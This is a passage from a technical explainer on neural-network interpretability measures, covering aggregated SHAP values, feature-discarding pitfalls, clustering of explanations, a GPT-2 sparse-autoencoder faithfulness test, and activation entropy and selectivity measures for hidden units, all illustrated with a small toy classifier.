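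Lundberg and colleagues split each Shapley value further to separate out joint effects. Their SHAP interaction values form a table for each prediction, with each feature's own effect on the diagonal and the joint effects of pairs elsewhere. In the small classifier, the diagonal entries for x1 and x2 are zero, and the two entries for the pair are x1·x2/2 each. In the additive model, the diagonal entries are x1/2 and x2/2, and the pair's entries are zero. Averaging the absolute values of these tables therefore distinguishes the two models. The explanation is much longer, however, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs.

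A check that takes less computation is to measure how much a feature's effect varies from one example to another. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) bases a measure on this idea. Changing x1 from -1 to +1 changes the small classifier's score by +2 or -2, depending on x2. In the additive model, the same change always changes the score by 1, so the variance is zero. The nonzero variance in the small classifier shows that x1 interacts with another feature, but not which one.

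Averaging also hides whether a feature has a large effect on a few people or a small effect on many. A feature with an attribution of 5 for one patient in 100 and 0 for the rest has the same average absolute attribution as one with 0.05 for everyone. A doctor would want to know about the first feature even if it ranks low overall. Lundberg and colleagues modelled mortality over twenty years of follow-up, using data on 14,407 people and 79 features. By keeping the individual explanations, they could identify rare risk factors with large effects.

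A large absolute average doesn't show that a feature improves the predictions. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) describes a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The passengers' ID numbers, which carry no useful information, received a clearly positive average SHAP value. The paper proposes multiplying each SHAP value by the true class before averaging, so that an attribution raises a feature's score only if it pushes the prediction towards the right answer. This removed the ID number's importance on examples that the trees had not been trained on.

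The correction also works well in the small classifier. The true class is x1·x2, and multiplying it by the Shapley value x1·x2/2 gives 1/2 for every input, so nothing cancels in the average. But the result measures how much x1 contributes to correct predictions. A feature that often pushes the network towards wrong answers could score close to zero even though it has a large effect on the output.

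### Can a feature with an average of zero be discarded?

Researchers often use averaged SHAP values to decide which features to focus on. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists examples from several sciences, including a study of wastewater treatment that examined the top 4 of 32 features and a study of ageing that picked out the top 20 of 48. Papry and colleagues go further and remove features whose average falls below a threshold. If the SHAP values are averaged with their signs, this can remove a measurement that raises the predicted risk at some times and lowers it at others.

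Averaging the absolute values of the attributions seems safer, since the result can be zero only if every attribution is zero. A zero attribution on a single input is weak evidence that the model ignores the feature. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example of cos(2πx1) + sin(2πx2), where the Shapley value of x1 is zero wherever the cosine is zero, although the function depends on x1. The paper suggests checking whether the Shapley values vary over the data, which works in this example because the features are independent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that when features are dependent, a feature's SHAP values can be zero on every input that occurs even though the model depends on that feature.

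A model with two inputs, a and b, illustrates the problem. The table gives the model's score for nine combinations of a and b. Only the four in bold occur, each with probability one quarter.

| | b = -1 | b = 0 | b = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = -1 | 3 | **-1** | 3 |
| a = 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| a = +1 | -3 | **1** | -3 |

On the inputs that occur, the score always equals a. For the input a = 1, b = 0, the average score is 0 before either feature is known. If a is added first, SHAP draws b independently of a, so b is 0 half of the time and -1 or +1 otherwise. The average score becomes 1/2·1 + 1/2·(-3) = -1, and a gets a credit of -1. If b is added first, the average score stays at 0, and adding a then raises it to 1, so a gets a credit of +1. The two credits average to 0. By symmetry, the same happens at a = -1, and at a = 0 both credits are zero. So a has a SHAP value of zero on every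 input that occurs, and b receives the whole score.

The cancellation depends on the scores of 3 and -3, which belong to inputs that never occur. Training does little to constrain such scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their own examples by using an optimisation program to search for functions with this property, so the examples show that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs in trained networks.

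Their repair is to explain the impossible inputs too:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately, so that every feature keeps its own values but loses its connection with the others.
2. Compute SHAP values for the shuffled examples, also using the shuffled data to fill in absent features.
3. Average the absolute values.

In the example above, shuffling makes both inputs nonzero a quarter of the time. In those cases the SHAP value of a is 2 or -2, so its average absolute value over all the shuffled inputs is 1/2, and nobody would discard a.

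Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP values are zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model doesn't depend on the feature on any of those combinations, which include all the real inputs. They also prove a version for small averages. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the absolute average for one of them on the shuffled data is at most ε. Then there is a function g that doesn't use that feature and satisfies

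average of (f - g)² over the shuffled data < d²·ε

The same bound, with an added term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation of Shapley values, even if its estimates aren't close to the true values.

This bound is weak when there are many features. Always answering 1/2 gives a mean squared error of at most 1/4 without using any features, so with ten features the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/400. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, ε would have to be below about 0.0000004. The bound also concerns error on the shuffled data. If the inputs are strongly correlated, real examples may make up only a tiny part of those data, and the error on real examples could be much larger.

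Shuffling can also make a useless feature look important. If we add x1 - x3 to the small classifier's score, nothing changes on real inputs, because x3 is a copy of x1, but x3 now has an absolute average of 1. The repair therefore makes people less likely to discard a needed feature but more likely to keep an unnecessary one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features, and offer the repair to people who use it for that anyway.

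In practice, testing a smaller model provides better evidence than averaging local explanations. Papry and colleagues found that weather data contributed little to their predictions and built networks without the unnecessary parts. One had half as many parameters as the original and a better F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms. Another had 92% fewer parameters and about the same accuracy.

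Sampling error is a separate problem. Two features with similar averages may swap ranks when the calculation is repeated. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) provides tests of whether the top ranks are stable, and sampling procedures that find the K most important features with a chosen probability. But the ranking in the example with a and b would pass any such test, since more samples would only confirm that the SHAP values of a are zero.

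### Averaging within groups of similar predictions

When a model treats different kinds of input differently, an alternative is to report several averages, or several typical explanations. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, do this with a method called GAM (Global Attribution Mapping), which can use attributions from LIME, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT:

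1. Take the absolute values of each explanation and divide them by their total, so that they become percentages.
2. Measure the distance between every two explanations by how differently they rank the features, giving more weight to features with large percentages.
3. Choose K explanations as centres, assign every other explanation to the nearest centre, and adjust the centres to reduce the distances within each group.
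4. Report each centre together with the size of its group.

Each centre in GAM is the explanation of an actual example, so it describes at least one prediction exactly as the local method did. Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B. Only A predicted the class in half of the examples, and only B did in the other half. A small network reached 99% accuracy. GAM split the LIME explanations of 2,000 test examples into a group of 953 with 93% of the importance on A and a group of 1,047 with 95% on B. A single average would have given each feature about half of the importance, which describes neither group. When A was the predictive feature in 75% of cases, GAM put 72% of the examples in the group for A.

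Explanations of real data rarely fall into such distinct groups. For a network that classifies mushrooms as poisonous or not, GAM formed three groups from DeepLIFT explanations of 1,000 examples. Spore print colour ranked first for 54% of the examples and odour for the rest, but on average the groups shared 8 of their top 10 features. It is hard to know whether such groups reflect different rules in the network or just divide a continuous range of explanations for convenience.

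GAM also discards information in its first two steps. In the small classifier, x1 and x2 have Shapley values of the same size in every prediction, so all four explanations become 50%, 50% and 0%. They form a single group, which shows neither direction nor joint effects. One of the two distance measures that Ibrahim and colleagues propose gives a distance of zero between explanations with the same ranking, so 51% and 49% would count as identical to 99% and 1%.

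In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel argue that SHAP values are a poor starting point for such groups. In their toy model, x3 and x4 have no effect when x6 is negative but still get nonzero SHAP values, because SHAP sometimes treats x6 as absent and fills in a positive value. A SHAP value for one prediction therefore already reflects the model's behaviour on other inputs. Gajewski and colleagues make the same criticism and replace absent features with values close to the example's own.

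Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, instead measures the accuracy lost by retraining without each feature. LOCO does this too, but R-LOCO records the losses separately for every example. It then groups examples with similar losses and averages the losses within each group. A new example gets the averages of the group whose members lie closest to it.

They tested the methods on artificial models with independent inputs and measured what share of the truly relevant features each method ranked at the top. On the toy model, R-LOCO found 97%, LIME 53% and SHAP 41%, while a single global ranking found 50%. On a harder model with products of features, R-LOCO fell to 67%, while LIME and SHAP each found 44%. On a real diabetes data set, grouping SHAP values with the same clustering method gave no better results than ordinary SHAP.

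A counterexample in the same work closely resembles the small classifier. The function is x2 when x1 is positive and -x2 when x1 is negative. If either input is removed, the best prediction is zero and the loss is x2², whatever the sign of x1. R-LOCO therefore can't distinguish positive x1 from negative x1. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed change in the prediction to each record, and say this makes the two cases easy to distinguish.

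Clustering inputs by their losses or signed changes doesn't seem to work. The inputs (-1, 0.5) and (1, -0.5) belong to different cases, but the function equals -0.5 at both. They therefore have the same losses and the same signed changes, so no clustering method could use these numbers to separate them. In the small classifier without x3, the signed changes only separate inputs where x1 and x2 agree from inputs where they differ, and the predicted class already does that. Splitting the data by the value of x2, as Herbinger and colleagues do in their toy model, works better, because averages within the two halves show both the direction of x1's effect and its dependence on x2.

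### Adding direction and reliability to a ranking

Instead of dividing the data, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, keep one ranking and report more about each feature in it. They select the k features with the highest absolute average SHAP values and then approximate the model's output by a linear formula in those features, after putting all variables on the same scale. The resulting table contains:

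- **Direction:** the feature's coefficient in the linear formula, which is positive if higher values go with higher outputs.
- **Uncertainty:** a standard error, a confidence interval and a p-value for the coefficient.
- **Fidelity:** the share of the variation in the model's output that the linear formula reproduces.
- **Stability:** how little the coefficients change when they are estimated again from random resamples of the examples.

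A feature can be important without having a clear direction. Kim and colleagues prove this with an output that contains the square of x1 and a smaller multiple of x2, where x1 is distributed symmetrically around zero. x1 is the more important feature by SHAP, but its linear coefficient is zero because the output rises as x1 moves away from zero in either direction. In a simulation with 100 repetitions, about 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction.

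Their results on seven real data sets show why fidelity and stability need separate entries. For a model of a power plant's output, the linear formula reproduced 98% of the variation, and every selected feature had a clear direction. For bicycle rentals, it reproduced only 40%, and 36% of the selected features had confidence intervals that included zero. For Californian house prices, fidelity was fairly high at 78%, but the coefficients were the least stable of all, so they could change if the analysis were repeated with other houses.

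For the small classifier, the table would give x1 and x2 an importance of 1/2 each, coefficients of zero and a fidelity of zero. This is more useful than the ranking alone because it shows that the features matter and that no linear summary describes how. It doesn't show why, since a U-shaped effect could produce the same entries. The confidence intervals also don't account for the use of SHAP to select features from the same data. Kim and colleagues designed the table for models that predict quantities and tested it mostly on random forests, so its value for neural network classifiers is unknown.

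### A test on the internal features of GPT-2

This leaves open whether an average attribution predicts what happens when someone changes the feature. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers call these numbers features because many respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, but they are internal to the model, not part of its input.

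The experiment had four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 on sentences from film reviews and record the autoencoder's 32,768 features for layer 7 at the last token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Train two probes to predict from these features whether a review is positive. One is linear and has an accuracy of 76.1%. The other is a network with 32 hidden units and has an accuracy of 73.5%.
3. Explain the probes with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the feature's difference from its average.
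4. Change individual features inside GPT-2 and measure the effect on the difference between its scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

Xie and Al-Moubayed changed features by ablation, which sets a feature to zero, and by steering, which adds a fixed amount to it. They compared both with a run in which the autoencoder reconstructed the activations with no feature changed, so reconstruction errors don't count as effects. They focused on 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences.

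The study evaluated each attribution method with two rank correlations. Importance is the correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of the measured effects, and direction is the correlation between their signed values. The table shows results for global scores and steering at the last token. Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

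| Probe | Global score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient method (identical) | 0.256* | -0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Network | SHAP | 0.279* | -0.157 |
| Network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | -0.046 |
| Network | Gradient method | 0.197 | -0.031 |

Attributions were thus weakly related to the size of the effects and unrelated to their direction. The weak relationship also depended on using all 116 features. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the steering test with ten random sets of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction.

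The three attribution methods agreed much more closely with each other than with the measured effects. For the network probe, the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. This agreement is not evidence of faithfulness, because the methods explain the same probe, use the same activations and compare them with the same 100 reference sentences. Any error from these shared choices affects all three methods. For the linear probe, the three formulas are equivalent, so the methods agree perfectly, but they fail equally to predict direction.

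### Local against global rankings on 100 sentences

Xie and Al-Moubayed then compared local SHAP values with the global average. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local values and the 20 with the largest global values, ablated each feature in turn, and calculated how well each ranking matched the effects of ablation. They repeated the comparison using only the features active in the sentence.

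| Probe | Features compared | Measure | Local SHAP | Global SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | Importance | 0.414 | -0.269 |
| Linear | Active only | Importance | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear | All | Direction | 0.135 | -0.158 |
| Linear | Active only | Direction | 0.144 | -0.311 |
| Network | All | Importance | 0.345 | -0.223 |
| Network | Active only | Importance | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Network | All | Direction | 0.102 | -0.239 |
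| Network | Active only | Direction | 0.094 | -0.438 |

With all features included, local SHAP predicted importance better than the global ranking in all 100 sentences. Most features are zero in any given sentence, so setting them to zero has no effect. A global ranking often puts such features near the top because they matter in other sentences, whereas local SHAP reflects which features are active in the sentence being explained. When only active features were compared, local SHAP's advantage disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the network. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that averaging preserves information about which features matter consistently.

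The advantage in direction remained, and they conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. The way they calculated the average suggests a more specific explanation. Their global score is the signed average, which for the linear probe equals

weight × (average activation in 2,000 test sentences - average activation in 100 reference sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the expected difference is zero. The sign of the observed difference depends on which sample happened to have the higher average, and choosing another 100 reference sentences could reverse it. The size of the score is less arbitrary, because features with large weights and variable activations tend to have larger chance differences. This would explain why the global score could still reflect importance.

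Local values don't have this problem. A feature's average includes many zeros, so an active feature is usually above its average, and its local value normally has the same sign as its weight. The probe weight is also a single number for each feature, and it predicted direction better than any other score in the steering test. A global score can therefore indicate direction, provided its signs don't cancel.

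Local SHAP was only weakly related to direction, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.14. Most of its advantage over the global score among active features comes from the global score's negative correlations. These may be partly accidental, because all 100 sentences share the same global ranking, and a few frequent features with the wrong sign would lower the correlation in many sentences at once. The p-values for the comparison, below 10⁻¹⁴, don't account for this because they were calculated as if the sentences were independent.

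### Adding and deleting a sentiment word

Low correlations could also mean that the measurements were too crude to detect a real effect. To check this, Xie and Al-Moubayed made pairs of sentences with a known difference. In 100 pairs, they deleted the only word in a sentence that appeared on a list of positive and negative words. In another 100, they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so the measurement worked moderately well.

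They then tested whether attributions could identify the features whose activation had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Local SHAP | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| Global SHAP | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Probe weight | 0.610 | 0.503 |

Attributions captured the effects of adding a word well but barely captured the effects of deleting one. Xie and Al-Moubayed think a deletion may spread small changes over many features. Another likely reason is that features that responded to the deleted word become inactive, and inactive features usually get small attributions. Hesse and colleagues found that saliency maps similarly fail to capture absent patterns.

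The insertion result is also weaker evidence about local explanations than it may seem. The global ranking is the same for every sentence, yet it did exactly as well as local SHAP. Since every insertion added nearly the same clause, a fixed list of features was apparently enough. The clause also came at the end of the sentence, close to the token whose activations the attributions describe, while a deleted word could be anywhere.

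The study's most important limit is that the attributions explain the probes, while the interventions measure effects in GPT-2. SHAP could describe a probe perfectly and still fail this test if GPT-2 uses the features differently from the probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people who interpret such features want to learn about the language model. But readers can't tell from the low correlations how much of the failure is due to SHAP and how much to the probes.

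Two smaller mismatches are that the effects concern only two possible next words, and that Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the steering strength with a different measure from the one they used to evaluate it. The results come from one small language model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. Repeating the study with absolute averages, and measuring interventions on the probes as well as on GPT-2, would show whether global SHAP scores do better when their signs can't cancel.

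## What does activation entropy measure?

Activation entropy measures how much a hidden unit's activation varies over a set of inputs. It gives a number for the unit, whereas saliency maps and importance scores give numbers for the inputs. *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings* (2021) uses activation entropy to score the importance of each unit in a network that classifies computer programs.

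### Computing the entropy of a unit

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, compute it as follows:

1. Run the trained network on a set of examples held out from training, and record the unit's activation for each one.
2. Sort the activations into bins.
3. Find the share p(t) of examples that fall into each bin t, and compute

H(T) = -Σ_t p(t) · log₂ p(t)

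T is the bin an example falls into, and the entropy is measured in bits. The entropy is zero if all the activations fall into one bin, and largest if they spread evenly over the bins. For ReLU units, Amjad and colleagues use two bins with the boundary at zero, so the entropy depends only on how often the unit is on.

In the small classifier, h1 is on for one input in four, so its entropy is -(1/4)·log₂(1/4) - (3/4)·log₂(3/4) = 0.811 bits. Unit h2 has the same entropy. Unit h3 is on for half of the inputs, so its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two bins. It has the highest entropy of any unit, although the output does not depend on it.

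### How the bins and the data affect the result

Bins are necessary because two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activation, except where a ReLU unit is off. Without bins, N examples would have N different values, and the entropy would be log₂ N whatever the network had learned. With m bins, the entropy can't exceed log₂ m, which is 1 bit for two bins and 6.64 bits for a hundred.

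*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates the effect of bin size with 512 examples from four equally common classes, whose activations in one layer form four clusters. The entropy of these same activations is close to zero if a single bin contains nearly all the points, 2 bits if each cluster has its own bin, and 9 bits if the bins are so small that each point has its own.

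If the bins have a fixed width, the entropy also depends on the scale of the activations. For example, if the bins have width 2 and start at zero, the activations of h1, which are 0 and 1, share a bin and the entropy is zero. If we multiply the weights and bias of h1 by 3 and divide its output weight by 3, the network's score stays the same for every input, but the activations of h1 become 0 and 3, and its entropy rises to 0.811 bits.

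*Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov, 2022) avoids this by dividing each unit's range of activations into equal-width bins, usually 100. However, a single extreme value can stretch the range. If one image produces an activation of 100 and all the others produce activations between 0 and 1, the others all land in the same bin. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead places the boundaries so that each bin contains equally many of the distinct values observed in a layer. If this were done separately for each unit, every unit whose activations are all different would get the maximum entropy, so entropy could not distinguish between those units.

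The choice of bins has caused a dispute about whether layers discard information about the input during training. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, confirmed that different binning can lead to opposite conclusions. They avoided the problem by training networks whose activations could take only a few values, so they could calculate the information exactly. Information about the input fell in the last hidden layer when the units used tanh, an S-shaped function, but not in the hidden layers of ReLU networks. According to *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), earlier binned estimates measured how tightly the activations cluster rather than how much information they carry about the input.

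Binning seems to matter less for ranking units within one layer. Amjad and colleagues removed units in order of their scores and found that finer bins hardly changed the results. But two bins were too coarse to show that one measure, Kullback-Leibler selectivity, rose from the first to the second layer of a network with sigmoid units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1.

Activation entropy also depends on the choice of inputs. If the small classifier's data contained only inputs with x1 = +1, h3 would always be on and its entropy would fall from 1 bit to zero. h1 would be on for half of the remaining inputs, so its entropy would rise to 1 bit. The order of the two units by entropy would reverse, although the units themselves would be unchanged.

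### Other measures with similar names

Published explanations use "entropy" for several other quantities, and a low value can mean very different things.

| What the entropy is taken over | Usual reading of a low value |
|---|---|
| Bins of one unit's activation | The unit hardly varies |
| Classes to which one unit responds | The unit is specific to a few classes |
| Units in one layer | A few units dominate the layer |
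| Positions in one heat map | The map is concentrated in a few places |

In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) use entropy over classes to find specialised units in an audio model. For each unit, they calculate the share of recordings in each class for which it is on, divide these shares by their total, and take the entropy. In the small classifier, h1 is on for half of class +1 and never for class -1, so the shares become 1 and 0 and the entropy is zero. This means that h1 responds to only one class, not that it is idle. For h3, the shares are equal and the entropy is 1 bit.

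Kawamura and colleagues first discard the 5% of units that are least active, because a unit that responds to a single recording would also have zero entropy. They then keep the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy and select from these the units with a high probability of responding to a particular class. In a model trained without class labels, they found such units for almost every class in eight data sets. In a similar model trained with labels, they found them for 87% of the classes on average.

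*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) also prioritizes the units with the lowest entropy among 24,576 units of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It computes this entropy over visual features. *TopK Language Models* (2025) computes entropy over the vocabulary of a language model. Its formula adds up a unit's activations for each token and divides by the length of the whole text, not by the number of times the token occurs. Common tokens therefore get larger shares, and a unit that responds equally to every token reaches the maximum entropy only if all tokens are equally common.

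*Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis* (2019) uses entropy to describe the pattern of activity across a whole layer. It feeds a network images of one class, converts the layer's activations into shares that add up to 1, and computes the entropy of those shares. *Layer Collapse Can be Induced by Unstructured Pruning* (2024) instead averages the activation entropies of the individual units to find layers that can be removed, and notes that this average isn't the entropy of the layer's joint state. In the small classifier, the average is 0.874 bits, but the three units together are in a different state for each of the four inputs, so their joint entropy is 2 bits.

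An example of entropy over positions comes from Chakravarty, Emre and colleagues (2024), in *Morph-SSL*. Their network predicts from a retinal scan when an eye will develop neovascular macular degeneration, a disease that can cause blindness. It produces a map M with 12 × 12 × 16 positions, which they treat as a saliency map. They divide the map by its total to get M′ and compute

H = -Σ_i M′(i) · log M′(i)

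where i runs over the positions. A low value means that the map concentrates on a few places. Chakravarty and colleagues hypothesise that this indicates visible abnormalities and a sudden progression of the disease, and the network uses the entropy to set how steeply the predicted risk rises over time. The number therefore belongs to one scan, while a unit's activation entropy needs a whole set of inputs.

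Ke, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Frequency Channel-Based CNN on Depression Identification*, use entropy to judge which parts of the brain matter to a classifier of electrical recordings. They search for an artificial input that activates the first layer as strongly as possible, then compute the entropy of each of the 20 electrodes' share of that input. They choose the bins for the entropy calculation with a clustering algorithm, because they consider equal-width bins inaccurate when data are scarce.

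Average entropy was low in the frontal region and both temporal regions, and the paper treats this as evidence that the classifier uses those regions. An earlier study of the same recordings had also pointed to them. But the paper's list of the electrodes with the lowest entropy includes two at the back of the head and none from the left temporal region. A simple pattern for one electrode in an artificial input also doesn't show that predictions would change without that electrode.

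The "entropy neurons" in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) are units that change the entropy of the model's output, making its predictions more or less certain. The name refers to this effect, not to how much the neurons' own activations vary.

### What low and high entropy show

A unit that has the same activation for every input can't help the network tell inputs apart. One could delete it and add its constant contribution to the next layer's biases without changing any prediction on those inputs. Amjad and colleagues therefore say that low or zero entropy suggests little influence on classification.

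With coarse bins, a unit can have zero entropy and still carry information. For example, a unit that computes relu(x1 + 2) outputs 3 when x1 is +1 and 1 when x1 is -1, so x1 can be read directly from its activation. But the unit is always on, so its entropy is zero when the boundary between bins is at zero. *The Simpler The Better* (2024), which uses on/off entropy to find layers to remove, distinguishes units that are always off from units that are always on. A relu unit that is always off contributes nothing, while one that is always on is linear, so the next layer can absorb its calculation. An always-on unit may therefore be unnecessary as a separate unit, but the information it carries may still be essential.

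A unit that matters only for rare inputs can also have low entropy. A unit that is on for one image in 1,000 has an entropy of about 0.01 bits, but it could determine the prediction for each of those images. Removing it would barely change average accuracy, but the people or cases affected might be the most important ones.

High entropy is even weaker evidence that a unit is important. The unit may respond to something that varies a lot but is unrelated to the class, such as background brightness, or later layers may not use the unit, just as the output does not use h3. Measures that take the class into account can correct for the irrelevant variation, but they can't show whether later layers use the unit.

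Bansal and colleagues compare the distribution of activation entropy over all the units of different networks. They associate low values with reliance on shortcuts and high values with memorisation of training examples. They advise against directly comparing networks with different numbers of layers, because the entropies of such networks fell in different ranges.

### Measures that take the class into account

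Mutual information subtracts the variation that remains within the classes:

I(T; Y) = H(T) - H(T | Y)

Here Y is the class, and H(T | Y) is the unit's entropy within each class, averaged with weights equal to the class frequencies. In the small classifier, h1 is on for half of the inputs of class +1, so its entropy there is 1 bit. It is always off for class -1, so its entropy there is zero. The average is 0.5 bits. Subtracting this from h1's total entropy gives 0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the class. For h3, the entropy within each class is 1 bit, so its mutual information with the class is zero.

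Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a unit with very low entropy can't carry much information about the class on average. The within-class part of the entropy is sometimes used by itself. *Pruning artificial neural networks* (2020) computes the on/off entropy of ReLU units within each class and treats low values as a sign of specialisation. But a unit that is always off also has zero entropy, so it would look perfectly specialised by this measure.

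Amjad and colleagues add a measure for units that single out one class among many. Kullback-Leibler selectivity, or KL selectivity, compares the unit's distribution within each class with its overall distribution, and reports the largest difference:

KL selectivity = max_y Σ_t p(t | y) · log₂ [p(t | y) / p(t)]

For h1, the sum is 0.208 bits for class +1 and 0.415 bits for class -1. h1 separates class -1 best because it is always off for that class but only sometimes on for class +1. KL selectivity is the larger sum, 0.415 bits, and mutual information is the average of the two, 0.311 bits, so KL selectivity is never smaller than mutual information. A unit that is on for one of two equally common classes and off for the other scores 1 bit on both measures, so Amjad and colleagues aren't quite right that the two are equal only when both are zero.

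The class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience, uses average activations and needs no bins:

class selectivity = (μ_max - μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over the other classes. For ReLU units, the index ranges from 0, when the average activation is the same for every class, to 1, when the unit is active for only one class. Morcos and colleagues assign 0 to units that are never active, since the formula would divide zero by zero.

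These are the results for the small classifier:

| Measure | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation entropy (bits) | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1 |
| Mutual information with the class (bits) | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 |
| KL selectivity (bits) | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0 |
| Class selectivity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output weight | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Here all three class-based measures separate the units that affect the output from the one that doesn't. This is partly luck, because a copy of h1 with an output weight of zero would get the same scores as h1.

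The measures can also give conflicting results. The next table compares four imaginary units in a classifier with ten equally common classes. Each unit's activation is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off.

| When the unit is on | Entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity | Class selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For every image of five classes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| For every image of one class | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 1 |
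| For 1% of the images of one class | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 1 |
| For a random half of all images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information is higher for a unit that divides the classes in half, while KL selectivity is higher for one that picks out a single class. Class selectivity doesn't distinguish a perfect detector of one class from a unit that almost never responds. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their class selectivity index doesn't measure information content, since a unit with a little information about every class gets a low value. They also found that batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, lowered the class selectivity of units in an image classifier but raised their mutual information with the class.

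Scoring units one at a time also misses synergy, the information that units provide only in combination. In the small classifier, h1 and h2 each provide 0.311 bits about the class, but together they determine it and provide 1 bit. Adding a unit that computes relu(x2) would create an extreme case. Like the two coin tosses, this unit and h3 would each have zero mutual information with the class but would determine it together. The opposite problem is redundancy, where two identical units both get high scores although the network could do without one of them.

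### Comparing a unit with the other units

A unit's mutual information with a class or concept is hard to judge without a standard of comparison. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, compare it with that of the other units in the network. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that a single brain cell might respond only to one's grandmother. Their method has three steps:

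1. Compute the mutual information between every unit and every concept.
2. For a given unit and concept, find the share p of all units that have at least as much information about the concept. The unit's **surprisal** is -log p, so it is high if few units do as well.
3. Divide this surprisal by the sum of the unit's surprisals for all the concepts. The result is its **selectivity** for the concept, which lies between 0 and 1.

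Knauer and Rodner then ask how likely such values would be if no unit had a special connection with any concept. Under this null hypothesis, the chance of a surprisal at least as high as the observed one is p. With C concepts, the chance of a selectivity of at least s is (1 - s)^(C-1). They take the smaller of these two chances and multiply it by 2NC, where N is the number of units, to correct for the number of tests.

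They applied this to TabPFN, a pretrained network for data in tables, using emergency department records. The concepts were groups of diagnostic codes. For each of four prediction tasks, they selected the unit and concept with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity.

| Prediction task | Concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital abnormalities | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
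| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The highest surprisal has the weakest p-value, which shows a limitation of the ranking. Some unit must rank first for every concept, even if all the mutual information is noise. With TabPFN's 2,304 units, a unit that ranks first without a tie always has a surprisal of log 2,304 = 7.74. Its probability of ranking first by chance is 1/N, and the correction multiplies this by 2NC to give 2C, which is more than 1. Surprisal alone can therefore never be significant, and Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result.

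A unit's selectivity also depends on the other units. In the small classifier, h1 has 0.311 bits of information about each of two concepts, "the class is +1" and "x1 is +1". It ties with h2 for the most information about the class, and its surprisal for the class is 0.41. All three units have at least 0.311 bits about x1, and h3 has more, so h1's surprisal for x1 is 0. Its selectivity for the class is therefore 1, although it is equally informative about both concepts.

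The tests assume that scores are independent across units and concepts, which is doubtful for units in connected layers and for related diagnoses. Selectivity also tends to be higher when fewer concepts are listed. Even so, no value exceeded 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found moderately selective units but no grandmother cells.

### From a unit to the inputs

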